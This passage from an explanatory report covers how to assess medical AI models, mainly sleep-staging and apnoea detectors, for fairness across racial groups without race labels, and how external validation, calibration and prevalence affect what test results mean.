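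Race data is often missing in the United States as well. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, report that health plans and providers lack it for most of their members and patients. Collecting it is expensive, and some people won't give their race because they fear discrimination. Rules for American lenders are stricter and generally forbid them to require applicants for credit cards or car loans to state their race, yet lenders must show that they don't discriminate. Much of the research on measuring racial gaps without race data therefore comes from lending.

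Even when racial or ethnic labels exist, they may not carry over to another country. The official American definition of Hispanic includes people of Spanish origin, so it would cover the patients in the Valladolid cohort. But most Hispanic people in American cohorts have family roots in Latin America, so OxiNet's score for Hispanic members of MESA can't be used to estimate its accuracy in Spain. Israeli statistics distinguish Jewish, Arab and other residents, and none of these groups corresponds to an American racial category.

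American institutions don't always record ethnicity the same way either. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021) combined medical images from several American sources but excluded patients labelled Hispanic or Latino, because only some of the datasets had the label and they coded it differently.

### Why a cohort's country can't replace the label

It may be tempting to treat CAP as a test on Italians and SLEEPAI as a test on Israelis. But both differ from MESA, the main training cohort for Attia and colleagues' pulse-wave model, in much more than the origins of their members:

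| | MESA | CAP | SLEEPAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median kappa | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Country | United States | Italy | Israel |
| Date | 2010–12 | Published 2001 | 2023–24 |
| People | Older adults from the community | Mostly patients with various sleep disorders | Patients with and without apnoea |
| Pulse samples per second | 256 | 128 | 75 |
| Oximeter | Nonin, fingertip | Unknown make | Nonin, wrist-worn |
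| Staging rules | AASM | Older rules | AASM |

Any of these differences could affect the score. Attia and colleagues also had no AHI or body mass index data for CAP, so they couldn't adjust for severity or weight. They had to exclude 45 of its 108 recordings, 39 because channels were missing and six because the signal was poor. Without ethnicity data, nobody can tell whether these exclusions affected one group more than another.

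Knowing the racial mix of each cohort helps less than one might expect. Suppose a model meets two cohorts, the second of which has older equipment:

| | Share in group B | Accuracy, group B | Accuracy, others | Whole cohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort 1 | 10% | 82% | 80% | 80.2% |
| Cohort 2 | 60% | 72% | 70% | 71.2% |

The model is 2 percentage points more accurate for group B than for others in both cohorts, but its overall accuracy is 9 points lower in the cohort where group B's share is 50 points higher. A straight line fitted through the two cohorts would wrongly imply that the model is 18 points less accurate for group B than for others. Statisticians call the mistake of inferring differences between groups from cohort averages the ecological fallacy.

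OxiNet's macro-F1 was higher in CFS (0.78), which is 59% Black, than in MESA (0.75), which is 28% Black. Within each cohort, however, OxiNet scored lower for Black participants than for white participants, a gap that the overall scores don't show.

### The limits that an unlabelled test sets

Suppose a model gives the right severity class to 80 of 100 people, and 20 of the 100 belong to one racial group. If race was not recorded, the test can't show how accurate the model is for that group. Its accuracy could be anywhere from 0%, if those 20 are the people it got wrong, to 100%, if they are all among the 80 it got right.

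If the model is right for 95 people, only five errors are left to distribute. At worst, all five affect members of the group, and the model is still right for 15 of the 20. Its accuracy for the group lies between 75% and 100%. In general, if $c$ is the overall accuracy and $g$ is the group's share of the people tested, the accuracy $a$ within the group satisfies

$$\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{1-c}{g}\right)\;\le\; a\;\le\;\min\left(1,\;\frac{c}{g}\right)$$

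The lower limit is above zero only if the overall error rate is smaller than the group's share. The table gives the lower limit for several cases, and the upper limit is 100% in all of them.

| Overall accuracy | Group is 5% of people | Group is 20% | Group is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| 90% | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| 95% | 0% | 75% | 90% |
| 99% | 80% | 95% | 98% |

The smaller a racial group's share of the test data, the worse a model can perform on that group and still get a good overall score. Without race labels, a million recordings would give the same limits on the group's score as a thousand, because the uncertainty comes from the missing labels and not from chance.

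Scores for individual recordings can narrow the range of possible average scores for a group. A sleep-staging model gets a separate score for each night, and few nights score close to 0 or 1. On the Bern registry, the SOMNUS ensemble had an average macro-F1 of 0.716, with a standard deviation of 0.112 between recordings. If the scores follow a bell curve, the lowest-scoring fifth of the recordings average about 0.56 and the highest-scoring fifth about 0.87. Any group that supplies a fifth of the recordings must therefore average between about 0.56 and 0.87. This rules out a complete failure for such a group, but it still allows a gap much larger than any that researchers have found between racial groups in sleep staging. The calculation also requires the group's share of the recordings, which is unknown for Bern.

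### Guessing race from a name, an address or a scan

A researcher can try to replace a missing label with a proxy, which is something recorded that correlates with race. The best-known American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines a person's surname and address with census data:

$$P(\text{race}\mid\text{surname, place})\;\propto\;P(\text{race}\mid\text{surname})\,P(\text{place}\mid\text{race})$$

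For example, suppose 40% of people with a certain surname belong to a group, and members of the group are four times as likely as others to live in a certain district. The odds that someone with this surname who lives in the district belongs to the group are 0.4/0.6 × 4, or 2.67 to 1, which is a probability of 73%. The formula assumes that, within each race, surname is unrelated to where people live.

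American regulators inferred borrowers' race from their names and addresses in a case against a car lender that ended in a $98 million settlement, as Kallus and colleagues describe. This method is of little use for public sleep data because archives remove names and addresses before sharing recordings. It also relies on American census tables, which don't apply to patients in Bern or Tel Aviv.

The medical data may itself contain a proxy for race. Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict self-reported race from chest X-rays, which radiologists can't normally do. The area under the ROC curve for identifying Black patients was 0.95 to 0.99 on held-out patients from the same source and 0.96 to 0.98 on patients from other sources. For chest CT, scored per scan, it was 0.96 on the original dataset and 0.87 to 0.90 on other datasets.

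The networks don't seem to rely on any single obvious trait. Body mass index alone predicted race barely better than chance, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.52 to 0.55, and the diseases present in the image predicted it with an area of only 0.57 to 0.61. Removing bone-density information from the X-rays left the networks' performance almost unchanged, at 0.94 to 0.96.

Even a proxy this good can be wrong about many of the people it flags if the group is small. A classifier with an area under the curve of about 0.97 might flag 90% of Black patients and 10% of everyone else. In the X-rays from Emory, where 44% of patients were Black, 88% of those flagged would be Black. In Stanford's CheXpert dataset, where 6% were Black, the figure would be only 36%. A researcher therefore can't assume that a proxy tested in one hospital will work as well in another.

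A race proxy derived from sleep recordings would have additional problems. If developers trained it on several cohorts with different racial mixes, it might learn to identify each cohort's amplifier instead of the sleeper's race. A noisy recording could also cause errors in both the predicted race and the predicted sleep stages, but the usual way of correcting for a proxy's mistakes assumes the two kinds of error are unrelated.

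### How proxy errors change a gap

Suppose that a model's accuracy is $a_1$ for members of a group and $a_0$ for everyone else. A proxy flags some people as members. Of those it flags, 80% really belong to the group, as do 10% of those it doesn't flag. If the proxy's mistakes are unrelated to the model's accuracy, the measured difference between the flagged and unflagged people is

$$(0.8a_1+0.2a_0)-(0.1a_1+0.9a_0)=0.7\,(a_1-a_0)$$

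A true gap of 0.14 then appears as 0.098. Mixing the groups makes them look more alike, so a study that uses a proxy may miss a real difference. A researcher who knows the 80% and 10% figures from a labelled sample can recover the true gap by dividing 0.098 by 0.7.

This correction is valid only if the model is equally accurate for flagged and unflagged members of the same racial group. For example, two sleep clinics might each have 100 patients. The north clinic has 70 white and 30 Black patients, and the south clinic has 30 white and 70 Black patients. The south clinic has older equipment, so the model is 70% accurate there and 80% accurate in the north, whatever the patient's race. The model's true average accuracy is 77% for white patients and 73% for Black patients, a gap of 4 points.

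A researcher who has only addresses, and counts everyone in the north as white and everyone in the south as Black, will measure a gap of 10 points. The proxy exaggerates the gap instead of shrinking it, because address affects accuracy directly. The correction makes the error worse, because it divides the 10 points by 0.4, the difference between the two clinics' shares of Black patients, and gives a gap of 25 points.

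Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, explain the same problem with loans. In their first example, a lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and no one in a poor one. In their second, the disadvantaged group has a higher approval rate than its neighbours in both places, but most of its members live in the poor neighbourhood. Chen and colleagues also propose an alternative to assigning each person one race. Someone with a 70% chance of being white counts as 0.7 of a white person and 0.3 of a Black person. The table applies both methods to all three examples:

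| Example | True gap | One race per person | Weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sleep clinics | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Loans that depend only on neighbourhood | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Loans that also depend on race | 10 | 46 | 18 |

The weighted method is exact if accuracy does not differ by race among people with the same proxy value, as in the first two examples. The earlier correction, with its factor of 0.7, instead assumes that accuracy does not vary with the proxy among people of the same race. An oximeter that reads too high in dark skin could violate the weighted method's assumption by making a model less accurate for Black patients than for white patients in the same clinic.

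Chen and colleagues point out that the second assumption holds automatically if the outcome is an algorithm's decision and the proxy includes all of the algorithm's inputs. This helps to check who gets a loan, but not whether a sleep model is right, because that also depends on the technician's label, which the model's inputs don't determine.

They tested both methods on about 17 million American mortgage applications with self-reported race, using only the applicant's neighbourhood as a proxy. Assigning one race per person overestimated the gaps in approval between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and weighting underestimated them. The true value does not always lie between the two estimates, however, since both are too high in the last row of the table. When the probability required to assign a race was raised from 50% to 90%, the share of applicants left out rose from 6.5%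 to 63%, and the overestimate also grew.

### Limits instead of a single estimate

Kallus and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, even unlimited data can't determine the gap exactly from a proxy unless the proxy perfectly predicts either race or the outcome. They recommend reporting the whole range of gaps that the data allow, calculated by applying the earlier limits separately to each value of the proxy and then combining them.

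Take 1,000 people and the proxy from before:

| | People | Members of the group | Model is right | Members for whom it is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 160 | 140 | 100 to 140 |
| Not flagged | 800 | 80 | 680 | 0 to 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 240 | 820 | 100 to 220 |

The model's accuracy for the group is therefore between 42% and 92%, compared with 25% to 100% without the proxy. The model could still be anywhere from 53 points less accurate for members than for others to 13 points more accurate. Dividing the measured 15-point gap between flagged and unflagged people by 0.7 gives a single figure of 21 points, but this relies on an assumption that these data can't test.

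In a study of 14,903 mortgage applications, Kallus and colleagues found that neither county nor income could show whether a racial gap in approvals existed. A second study used better proxies to test a formula that recommends a high or low dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. It covered 4,891 patients whose best dose was known. The researchers hid the patients' race and used variants of two genes, which are related to both race and the right dose, as proxies. The resulting limits on the possible racial gap were narrow enough to show that the formula was worse at recognising the need for a high dose in Asian patients than in other patients. The researchers could not tell whether it was worse at this for white or Black patients, even after they added current medication to the proxies.

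For sleep studies, a useful proxy for race would likewise have to predict either race or the model's errors very well. Many archives contain only age, sex, weight and medical history, so the limits on any estimate are likely to be wide.

### Measuring skin pigment

If the concern is that an optical sensor works less well on dark skin, researchers can record skin colour itself. A colorimeter measures the skin's lightness $L^*$ and its yellowness $b^*$, from which one can calculate the individual typology angle:

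$$\text{ITA}=\arctan\left(\frac{L^*-50}{b^*}\right)\times\frac{180}{\pi}$$

With a yellowness of 15, a lightness of 65 gives an angle of 45° (light skin), and a lightness of 35 gives −45° (very dark skin). Unlike a race label, the angle has the same meaning in Bern, Tel Aviv and Cleveland.

Sleep studies have started to record skin tone, though not always with instruments. In *Polysomnography validation of SANSA to detect obstructive sleep apnea*, Goldstein, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) tested a chest patch designed for home use on 340 participants during PSG in sleep laboratories at seven sites. They recorded each participant's type on the six-category Fitzpatrick scale, which was originally meant to describe how skin reacts to the sun. About 26% had one of the three darker types.

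With the 4% rule for hypopnoeas, the patch detected moderate or severe apnoea in 88% of people who had it and correctly ruled it out in 87% of the others. The article describes the participants as diverse in race and skin tone but gives no results for separate groups, so readers can infer little more than if skin tone had not been recorded. Overall accuracy was 88%, so by the formula above, accuracy in people with darker skin could be anywhere from 54% to 100%.

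Publishing the results by skin type would help, but the comparison would be imprecise. Roughly 39% of the participants had moderate or severe apnoea. If the proportion was the same among those with darker skin, about 34 of them had it, and the 95% interval for the difference in detection rate between participants with darker and lighter skin would be about ±13 points.

Measuring pigment also can't replace a race label for every purpose, because it won't reveal a gap caused by late referral or by older equipment at hospitals in Black neighbourhoods. And researchers can't measure the skin of people whose recordings were archived twenty years ago.

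### Searching for the people a model serves worst

A researcher can also leave race aside and look for any sizeable group for which the model does badly. This means dividing people by what the cohort did record, such as age, weight, AHI, other diseases and signal quality, and searching for combinations with low accuracy. Singh and colleagues' method for finding subgroups in which a model has deteriorated, described earlier, works in a similar way. The search still needs reference labels for the model's output.

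The search for the worst-performing group should use half of the people, and the final measurement of its accuracy should use the other half, because the worst of many groups will look bad by chance alone. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of 20 separate groups of 100 people. The lowest measured accuracy will typically be about 73%.

In Valladolid, such a search would probably have found the patients with COPD, whom OxiNet often misclassified. But this kind of search can miss a racial gap. If a model fails because of skin pigment, and pigment is unrelated to age, weight and every other recorded variable, its errors will be spread evenly across all the groups the researcher can define. A search that finds no gap is therefore weak evidence that a model works equally well for every race.

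### Asking a sample of patients

The most reliable solution is to ask patients their race, and a hospital doesn't need to ask all of them. If a tenth of the patients in the Bern registry were in a particular group, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 100 of its members. With the variation between recordings reported above, the 95% interval for the gap in macro-F1 would be about ±0.02.

If the group is rarer, the researcher can use a proxy to choose whom to ask their race, so that the sample includes more of the group's members, and then measure the gap using the answers instead of the proxy. People from the oversampled part must get less weight in the averages. The proxy's mistakes then make the estimate somewhat less precise but don't bias it. The same sample also shows how often the proxy is wrong, and whether the model is equally accurate for group members the proxy flagged and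 those it missed.

Some patients will refuse to state their race, and those who refuse because they fear discrimination may differ from those who answer. A study should report how many refused and how much the result could change if they differed. Researchers can no longer ask the patients in CAP and other anonymous archives.

### Privacy and the need to check

Storing patients' race creates risks, because the data could leak or someone could use them to treat patients differently. If the label is predicted, the patient also never agreed to it and may reject it. But without any labels, a hospital can't tell whether a model works less well for some racial groups, and the patients this would harm are often the ones privacy rules are meant to protect.

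Researchers can reduce this conflict because an audit needs group averages, not a permanent label for each person. *Quantification* is the task of estimating how many people in a set belong to a group without deciding who they are. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) applies it to audits. Suppose that a model is right for 800 people and wrong for 200, and that a proxy flags 90% of a group's members and 10% of others. If it flags 26% of the people for whom the model was right, the group's share among them is

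$$\frac{0.26-0.10}{0.90-0.10}=20\%$$

or 160 people. If it flags 34% of the others, the share there is 30%, or 60 people. The model's accuracy is then 160/220, or 73%, for the group and 82% for everyone else. The auditor needs only the two totals. However, the method assumes that the proxy makes mistakes at the same rate whether the model was right or wrong, so a noisy signal that confuses both would bias it.

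A hospital could ask a sample of patients to report their race voluntarily, store the answers apart from medical records, and release only averages for large groups. This seems a better compromise than predicting everyone's race. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, leaves some room for collecting such data by allowing developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards.

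In the United States, one legal reason to look for gaps between groups has weakened. *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026), from the health-policy research organisation KFF, describes a new rule by which the federal health department stopped using disparate impact to identify discrimination under Title VI, a civil rights law. Disparate impact is the principle that a neutral rule can be discriminatory if it harms one group more than another. Hospitals may now have less incentive to collect the data that would reveal such harm.

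### Race as an input and race as a label for checking

The debate over removing race from medical formulas is about a different use of the same information. Doctors estimate kidney function from a blood test, and older equations adjusted the result if the patient was Black. The widely used 2009 version multiplied it by 1.159. An estimate of 55, below the usual cut-off of 60 for reduced kidney function, became 64 for a Black patient with the same blood test result, age and sex. Pharmacy Times (2026) reports that such equations may have hidden the severity of disease in Black patients, and that international guidelines have opposed using race in them since 2024.

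*From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reports that a new equation dropped race in 2021, but that health systems have adopted it unevenly. Other formulas have changed more slowly. A study described in the trade magazine For The Record identified 48 clinical calculators, only seven of which had been modified to exclude race. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that by November 2026, a growing number of medical specialties and institutions had moved away from race-based tools.

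Critics object that a formula without race may be less accurate. The Digital Medicine Society replies that the aim is to use the social and clinical factors that matter most, not to remove race everywhere. Researchers can test whether accuracy suffers, but only if they know the patients' race. Stanford Health Policy's *The Complexities of Race Adjustment in Health Algorithms* describes a study of how the 2021 kidney equation, which doesn't use race, affected the care of different racial groups. The researchers needed race labels to compare those groups.

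A model may also use information about race even when race isn't one of its inputs. Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained only to find disease in chest X-rays, froze it, and trained a new final layer to predict race from its internal features, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.86. This shows that the features contained information about race, but not that the network's disease predictions depended on it. Doctors couldn't check for this by looking at the X-rays, because they can't see a patient's race in them.

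For OxiNet, adding race as an input might reduce the average error for Black patients if the oximeter is causing that error. But it would apply the same correction to everyone labeled Black, including people with light skin whose readings were accurate. Measured skin pigment would be a better input. The developers would still need race labels to check whether the correction had eliminated the difference in error between racial groups.

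## What a passed external test says about use in practice

Almost all the evidence on sleep models comes from archived recordings. A good score on them shows that a model can interpret signals from people and equipment it did not train on, but not that patients would benefit if their doctors used it. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns that readers may wrongly take "validated" to mean approved for clinical use, and that many models with some form of validation still perform poorly.

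### From old recordings to patient outcomes

Evidence about a model can be collected in four steps, each closer to ordinary care than the one before:

| Step | Data | Who acts on the output | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archived external cohorts | Old recordings from other studies | Nobody | Accuracy for other people, sensors and scorers |
| Silent prospective run | New patients as they arrive | Nobody, because staff can't see it | Accuracy with current patients, equipment and missing data |
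| Trial | New patients, with and without the model | Clinicians | Effects on decisions and health |
| Monitoring after release | All patients in ordinary use | Clinicians | Changes over time and rare failures |

Tests on archived data are cheap, and researchers can repeat them in many places. For example, *Retrospective external validation of the Mayo Delirium Prediction tool* (Venturini, Schmutz Gelsomino and colleagues, 2026) applied a tool from a large American hospital to the records of Swiss inpatients.

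In a silent run, the model processes each new patient's data in real time, but staff don't see the result, so it can't influence treatment or the reference labels. The run exposes problems that don't show up in a cleaned archive, such as a probe that falls off during the night. Levy and colleagues could exclude short nights from their test of OxiNet, but a clinic has to handle every patient who sleeps badly.

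A trial is necessary because even an accurate model may do little for patients. Suppose a model correctly flags 90 people with sleep apnoea. If 60% of them go for a sleep study, and half of those use their treatment regularly, only 27 benefit. A trial would also measure harms, such as unnecessary nights in a laboratory and false reassurance from negative results.

Comparisons without random assignment are hard to interpret, although they are easier to run than randomized trials. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, describes a system that automatically calls a hospital's emergency team to patients who may be getting worse. Introducing the system was associated with fewer inpatient deaths. Deaths matter more to patients than a model's accuracy, but the association alone can't show that the alerts caused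 the difference, because staffing or treatment may also have changed.

Few models are externally validated or tested in live clinical practice. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models* reviewed seven models for patients with an abdominal infection caused by dialysis. One had been externally validated, or three under a looser definition, and none had been validated prospectively or studied for its effect on patients. Friedman, Parchure and colleagues, in *Machine Learning Multimodal Model for Delirium Risk Stratification* (2025), knew of only four earlier publications on how machine-learning models for delirium performed in live clinical practice, and three of those tested the same model.

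Zvuloni, Celi and Behar (2023), in *Generalization in medical AI*, propose a different scale, based on the data that developers have from new places:

- **Level 0:** they split a single dataset into training and test sets.
- **Level 1:** they train on some datasets and test on others, as most of the sleep studies above did.
- **Level 2:** they have recordings from the new hospital but no reference labels, and use the recordings to adapt the model.
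- **Level 3:** the hospital has labelled data of its own, and repeatedly updates and retests the model as its patients and methods change.

Levels 2 and 3 change the model, so the original version's external test scores no longer exactly measure the changed version's performance. No level requires comparing patients treated with and without the model, so a model can reach level 3 without any evidence that it helps patients.

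### How prevalence changes the meaning of a positive result

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a model flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the model does not flag. Suppose a model detects moderate or severe apnoea with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%. The table shows its results for 1,000 people in a sleep clinic, half of whom have the condition, and for 1,000 people in the community, a tenth of whom do.

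| | Clinic | Community |
|---|---|---|
| People with apnoea | 500 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 450 | 90 |
| Wrongly flagged | 75 | 135 |
| Missed | 50 | 10 |
| Positive results that are right | 86% | 40% |
| Negative results that are right | 89% | 99% |

The same calculation is shorter in odds:

$$\text{odds after a positive result}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1-\text{specificity}}$$

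A positive result multiplies the odds of having the disorder by 0.90/0.15, or 6. In the clinic, the odds rise from 1:1 to 6:1, a probability of 86%. In the community, they rise from 1:9 to 6:9, a probability of 40%.

Friedman and colleagues' delirium model shows the same effect with real patients. They balanced their training data so that about half the admissions involved delirium, a sudden state of confusion common in older hospital patients. On these data, sensitivity was 82%, specificity was 83%, and 84% of positive results were right. In live use, sensitivity was 83% and specificity was 90%. But delirium was much rarer there, and the published F1 score of 0.31 implies that only about 19% of positive results were right.

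Sensitivity and specificity depend on the case mix, as accuracy does. Sensitivity may be lower in the community because fewer cases there are severe. Specificity may be higher because fewer people without the condition are just below the cut-off. The 40% in the table could therefore be too low or too high for a real community, and a researcher has to test the model there to find out.

### Why risk estimates fail before rankings do

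Suppose the model reports a probability of apnoea, and its developers set the probabilities using clinic patients. It gives 86% to everyone it flags and 11% to everyone it clears. In the community, the correct figures would be 40% and 1%. The area under the ROC curve is 0.875 in both places, because people with the higher estimate are still more likely to have apnoea. But in the community, both estimates are more than twice as high as they should be.

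Calibration is the agreement between estimated risks and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, 10 of every 100 people with an estimated risk of 10% have the condition. Rankings are less fragile than calibration because they stay correct when everyone's risk rises or falls without changing the order.

Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe four increasingly strict levels of calibration. Mean calibration requires only that the average estimated risk match the overall rate of the condition. Weak calibration also requires that the estimates not be too extreme or too moderate, which researchers check with the calibration slope. The ideal slope is 1, and a slope below 1 means high estimates are too high and low estimates too low. Moderate calibration requires the estimated risk to match the observed rate at every level of estimated risk. Strong calibration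 requires this match for every combination of patient traits, which the paper calls utopian.

Poor calibration can matter more than a small difference in how well two models rank patients. Van Calster and colleagues compare two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, tested on two million patients. NICE Framingham had an area under the curve of 0.776 and QRISK2-2011 had 0.771, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. If doctors offered treatment at a predicted risk of 20% or more, NICE Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and QRISK2-2011 would select 110.

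If only the prevalence has changed, the correction is simple. In the apnoea example, multiplying the odds by 1/9 turns 6:1 into 6:9, the correct 40%. But it is risky to assume that nothing else has changed, as another of the paper's examples shows. Researchers developed a model for blocked coronary arteries at 18 European and American centres, where 31% of patients had the disease, and later tested it in Innsbruck, where 44% did. The model overestimated risk in Innsbruck, although the difference in prevalence alone would have made it underestimate. The calibration slope was 0.63 and the intercept was −1.04, so an estimated risk of 50% corresponded to an actual risk of about 26%. The researchers had to refit the model with local outcomes.

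A model that estimates the AHI can likewise rank patients perfectly and still put many of them in the wrong severity class.

A model's ranking of patients by risk can also fail in a new population. *Predicting complications in hypertensive disorders of pregnancy* tested a model that predicts the risk of a baby dying around birth on women in Ghana with high blood pressure disorders. The area under the curve was 0.52, barely better than guessing, and the calibration slope was 0.08. Recalibration would not fix this, because the model hardly separates high-risk pregnancies from low-risk ones.

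### Why no validation is final

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that a model's performance will vary between places and over time because patients and measurements do. One of its examples is a model of the risk of dying in hospital from Covid-19, which researchers tested in 24 cohorts from 16 countries. The pooled area under the curve was 0.77, but the expected range in a new cohort was 0.63 to 0.87. The expected range for the ratio of observed to predicted deaths was 0.23 to 1.89, so a hospital could find that the model predicts about four times as many deaths as occur, or only about half as many. The hospital could not tell from one favourable external test which to expect.

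The calibration of EuroSCORE, a model that predicts the risk of dying after heart surgery, drifted after its release. In 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland, mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8% between 2001 and 2011, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, about 2.7 times the actual mortality. The area under the curve, which measures how well the model ranks patients by risk, showed no systematic decline over the same period, so a team that monitored only that measure would have missed the problem.

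A successful model can also seem less accurate once doctors act on its predictions. If they treat the patients it flags and prevent some of the deaths, the predicted risks will look too high, even though they would have been right without the treatment.

According to the paper, good results from dozens of varied locations would be reassuring but would not guarantee good results at the next one. The paper recommends testing a model locally before use and then monitoring it.

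### A maternal-risk model in Nigeria

A 2026 study took a model that identifies high-risk pregnancies from Asian benchmark data to three hospitals in southwestern Nigeria. The model combines several machine-learning methods and uses age, blood pressure, heart rate, blood glucose and body temperature. The test used 382 clinical records. Yesil (2026), in *Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care*, gives these results:

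| | Internal test | Nigerian hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.964 | 0.865 |
| Sensitivity at 80% specificity | 95.7% | 74.5% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.045 | 0.234 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap between estimate and outcome across groups of people with similar estimates, so the estimates in Nigeria were off by about 23 percentage points on average. The model would miss about 25 of every 100 high-risk women instead of four, even though an area under the curve of 0.865 would look respectable in most papers.

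The model did worst in the third of women with the highest blood glucose. The area under the curve there was 0.581, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.430 to 0.732, so the model may have been no better than guessing. Some loss is expected, because women with similar glucose levels are harder to tell apart, especially for a model that uses glucose as an input. The false-positive rate is more worrying, because the model flagged 67% of the women in this group who were not at high risk.

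Yesil describes this as misclassifying two thirds of diabetic pregnant women, which overstates the finding. The rate excludes women who really were at high risk, and women in the top third for glucose do not necessarily have diabetes.

The choice of training data made a large difference. Models trained on one public collection scored 0.920 in Nigeria, while those trained on another scored 0.816. Simple recalibration and a plain logistic regression preserved performance better than the complex combination of methods. The researchers also had to remove 1,987 duplicate records that could have caused leakage between the training and test sets.

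### A delirium model at a second hospital

Friedman and colleagues' delirium model kept most of its accuracy in a new setting. It uses medical records and nurses' and doctors' notes to estimate the daily delirium risk of each patient aged 60 or over outside intensive care. Staff at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York see the result as a colour, and a specialist team uses it to decide whom to assess first with a standard bedside test.

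A 2026 study ran the model live, without retraining, at Mount Sinai Morningside, another hospital in the same health system. *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing* (Yesil, 2026) reports an area under the curve of 0.91 at Morningside and 0.94 at the original hospital. Of the model's positive results, 25.9% were correct at Morningside, compared with 19.4% at the original hospital. This difference may not reflect better performance, because Morningside's patients were older and delirium was probably more common there.

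This is stronger evidence than a test on archived data, because the model used records as staff wrote them. But two hospitals in one system may share record-keeping habits, so the result is weaker evidence of how the model would perform at a hospital elsewhere.

After the model went live at Morningside, the monthly delirium detection rate rose from 9.2% to 19.6%, which Yesil interprets as catching twice as many cases. But in the earlier study, Friedman and colleagues defined the detection rate as the share of assessments that found delirium. If the second study used the same definition, the rate could have doubled just because staff assessed fewer low-risk patients.

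The counts from the original hospital are more informative. Over 13 months before the hospital used the model, staff found delirium in 184 of 3,992 assessed admissions. Over 13 months with the model, they found it in 519 of 3,031. Daily doses of sedatives and antipsychotic drugs also fell. But the periods were five years apart, and the later patients were sicker and stayed a median of 13 days instead of 7, which left more time for delirium to develop. The Morningside study did not show shorter stays or fewer complications.

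In the live test, 17% of the assessed admissions had delirium, but the published sensitivity, specificity and F1 score together imply a rate of about 3%. The researchers may have counted unassessed patients as free of delirium, since 519 cases are 2.6% of the 19,615 admissions in the test. If so, the sensitivity of 83% is probably too high, because the team assessed high-risk patients first and would have found few of the cases that the model had rated as low risk.

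The same problem would affect a sleep clinic that offered PSG only to people flagged by a model. The clinic could easily count false alarms, but it would learn about missed cases only if it also tested a random sample of the people the model cleared. In the community example above, only 10 of the 775 cleared people have apnoea, so a random sample of 200 would contain two or three. Monitoring sensitivity therefore requires many PSGs when the condition is rare.

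### What archived sleep recordings leave out

Archived recordings come mostly from older equipment, so they can't show how a model would work with a new ring or watch. They also leave out many people, because clinical cohorts contain only those who reached a sleep clinic, and the volunteers in SHHS and MESA were mostly older Americans. A model meant to find apnoea in people without access to a specialist needs to be tested on such people.

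Recordings also can't show what clinicians do with the output. A doctor who gets many false alarms may start to ignore every alarm, while one who trusts the model too much may cancel a PSG after a negative result. Cancelling the PSG could leave severe apnoea untreated in a patient with COPD, a group OxiNet often misclassified. The model's effect may also differ by race if doctors follow up the same result differently in patients of different races.

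### A sleep apnoea feature on a watch

In September 2024 the FDA cleared an Apple Watch feature that notifies wearers of possible moderate or severe sleep apnoea. The watch's motion sensor detects small wrist movements linked to disturbed breathing, and the feature evaluates them over 30 days. Because it doesn't rely on blood oxygen readings, the optical effect of skin pigment on oximeters should not affect it.

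Apple's technical paper reports a validation study of more than 1,400 participants, with a sensitivity of 66.3% and a specificity of 98.5%. Apple states that everyone the feature flagged had at least mild apnoea. If 1,000 people wore the watch and 100 of them had moderate or severe apnoea, the feature would correctly notify about 66 of those 100, miss the other 34, and wrongly notify about 14 of the remaining 900 people. About 83% of notifications would be right, twice the share for the hypothetical model above.

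The device misses a third of the people with the condition in order to keep false alarms rare. That is sensible for a device that millions of healthy people wear, since even a small rate of false alarms would send many of them to a doctor. But some of the people it misses may take the lack of a notification as a sign that they are healthy. The accuracy figures don't measure how many do, or how many of those notified go on to get a diagnosis and treatment.

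### What guidelines and regulators ask for

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) gives a 27-item checklist of what studies should report when they develop or test a clinical prediction model. It replaces a 2015 version and covers both traditional statistics and machine learning. Test data should represent the people on whom doctors will use the model and should include no one from the training data. The checklist also includes performance estimates with confidence intervals for important subgroups, such as sociodemographic groups. Thapa and colleagues have not yet comprehensively compared SleepFM-2's performance across such subgroups.

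A study can follow the checklist completely and still describe a poor model. PROBAST+AI is a companion tool for judging whether a study's design makes its results untrustworthy. *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes* reports that the tool has 34 questions, 16 about how researchers developed the model and 18 about how they tested it. The questions cover four areas, which are the participants, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. *Machine learning-based mortality risk prediction models* adds that the tool has new criteria for algorithmic bias and for how well the data represent patients. A single unfavourable answer is enough to rate a whole area as at high risk of bias.

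In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. It recommends that manufacturers test on data that are independent of the training data and representative of the intended patients, and that they report performance by traits such as race, sex and age. Like the agency's draft guidance on oximeters, it is not binding. *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices* treats a test in a different geographical and clinical setting as the ideal.

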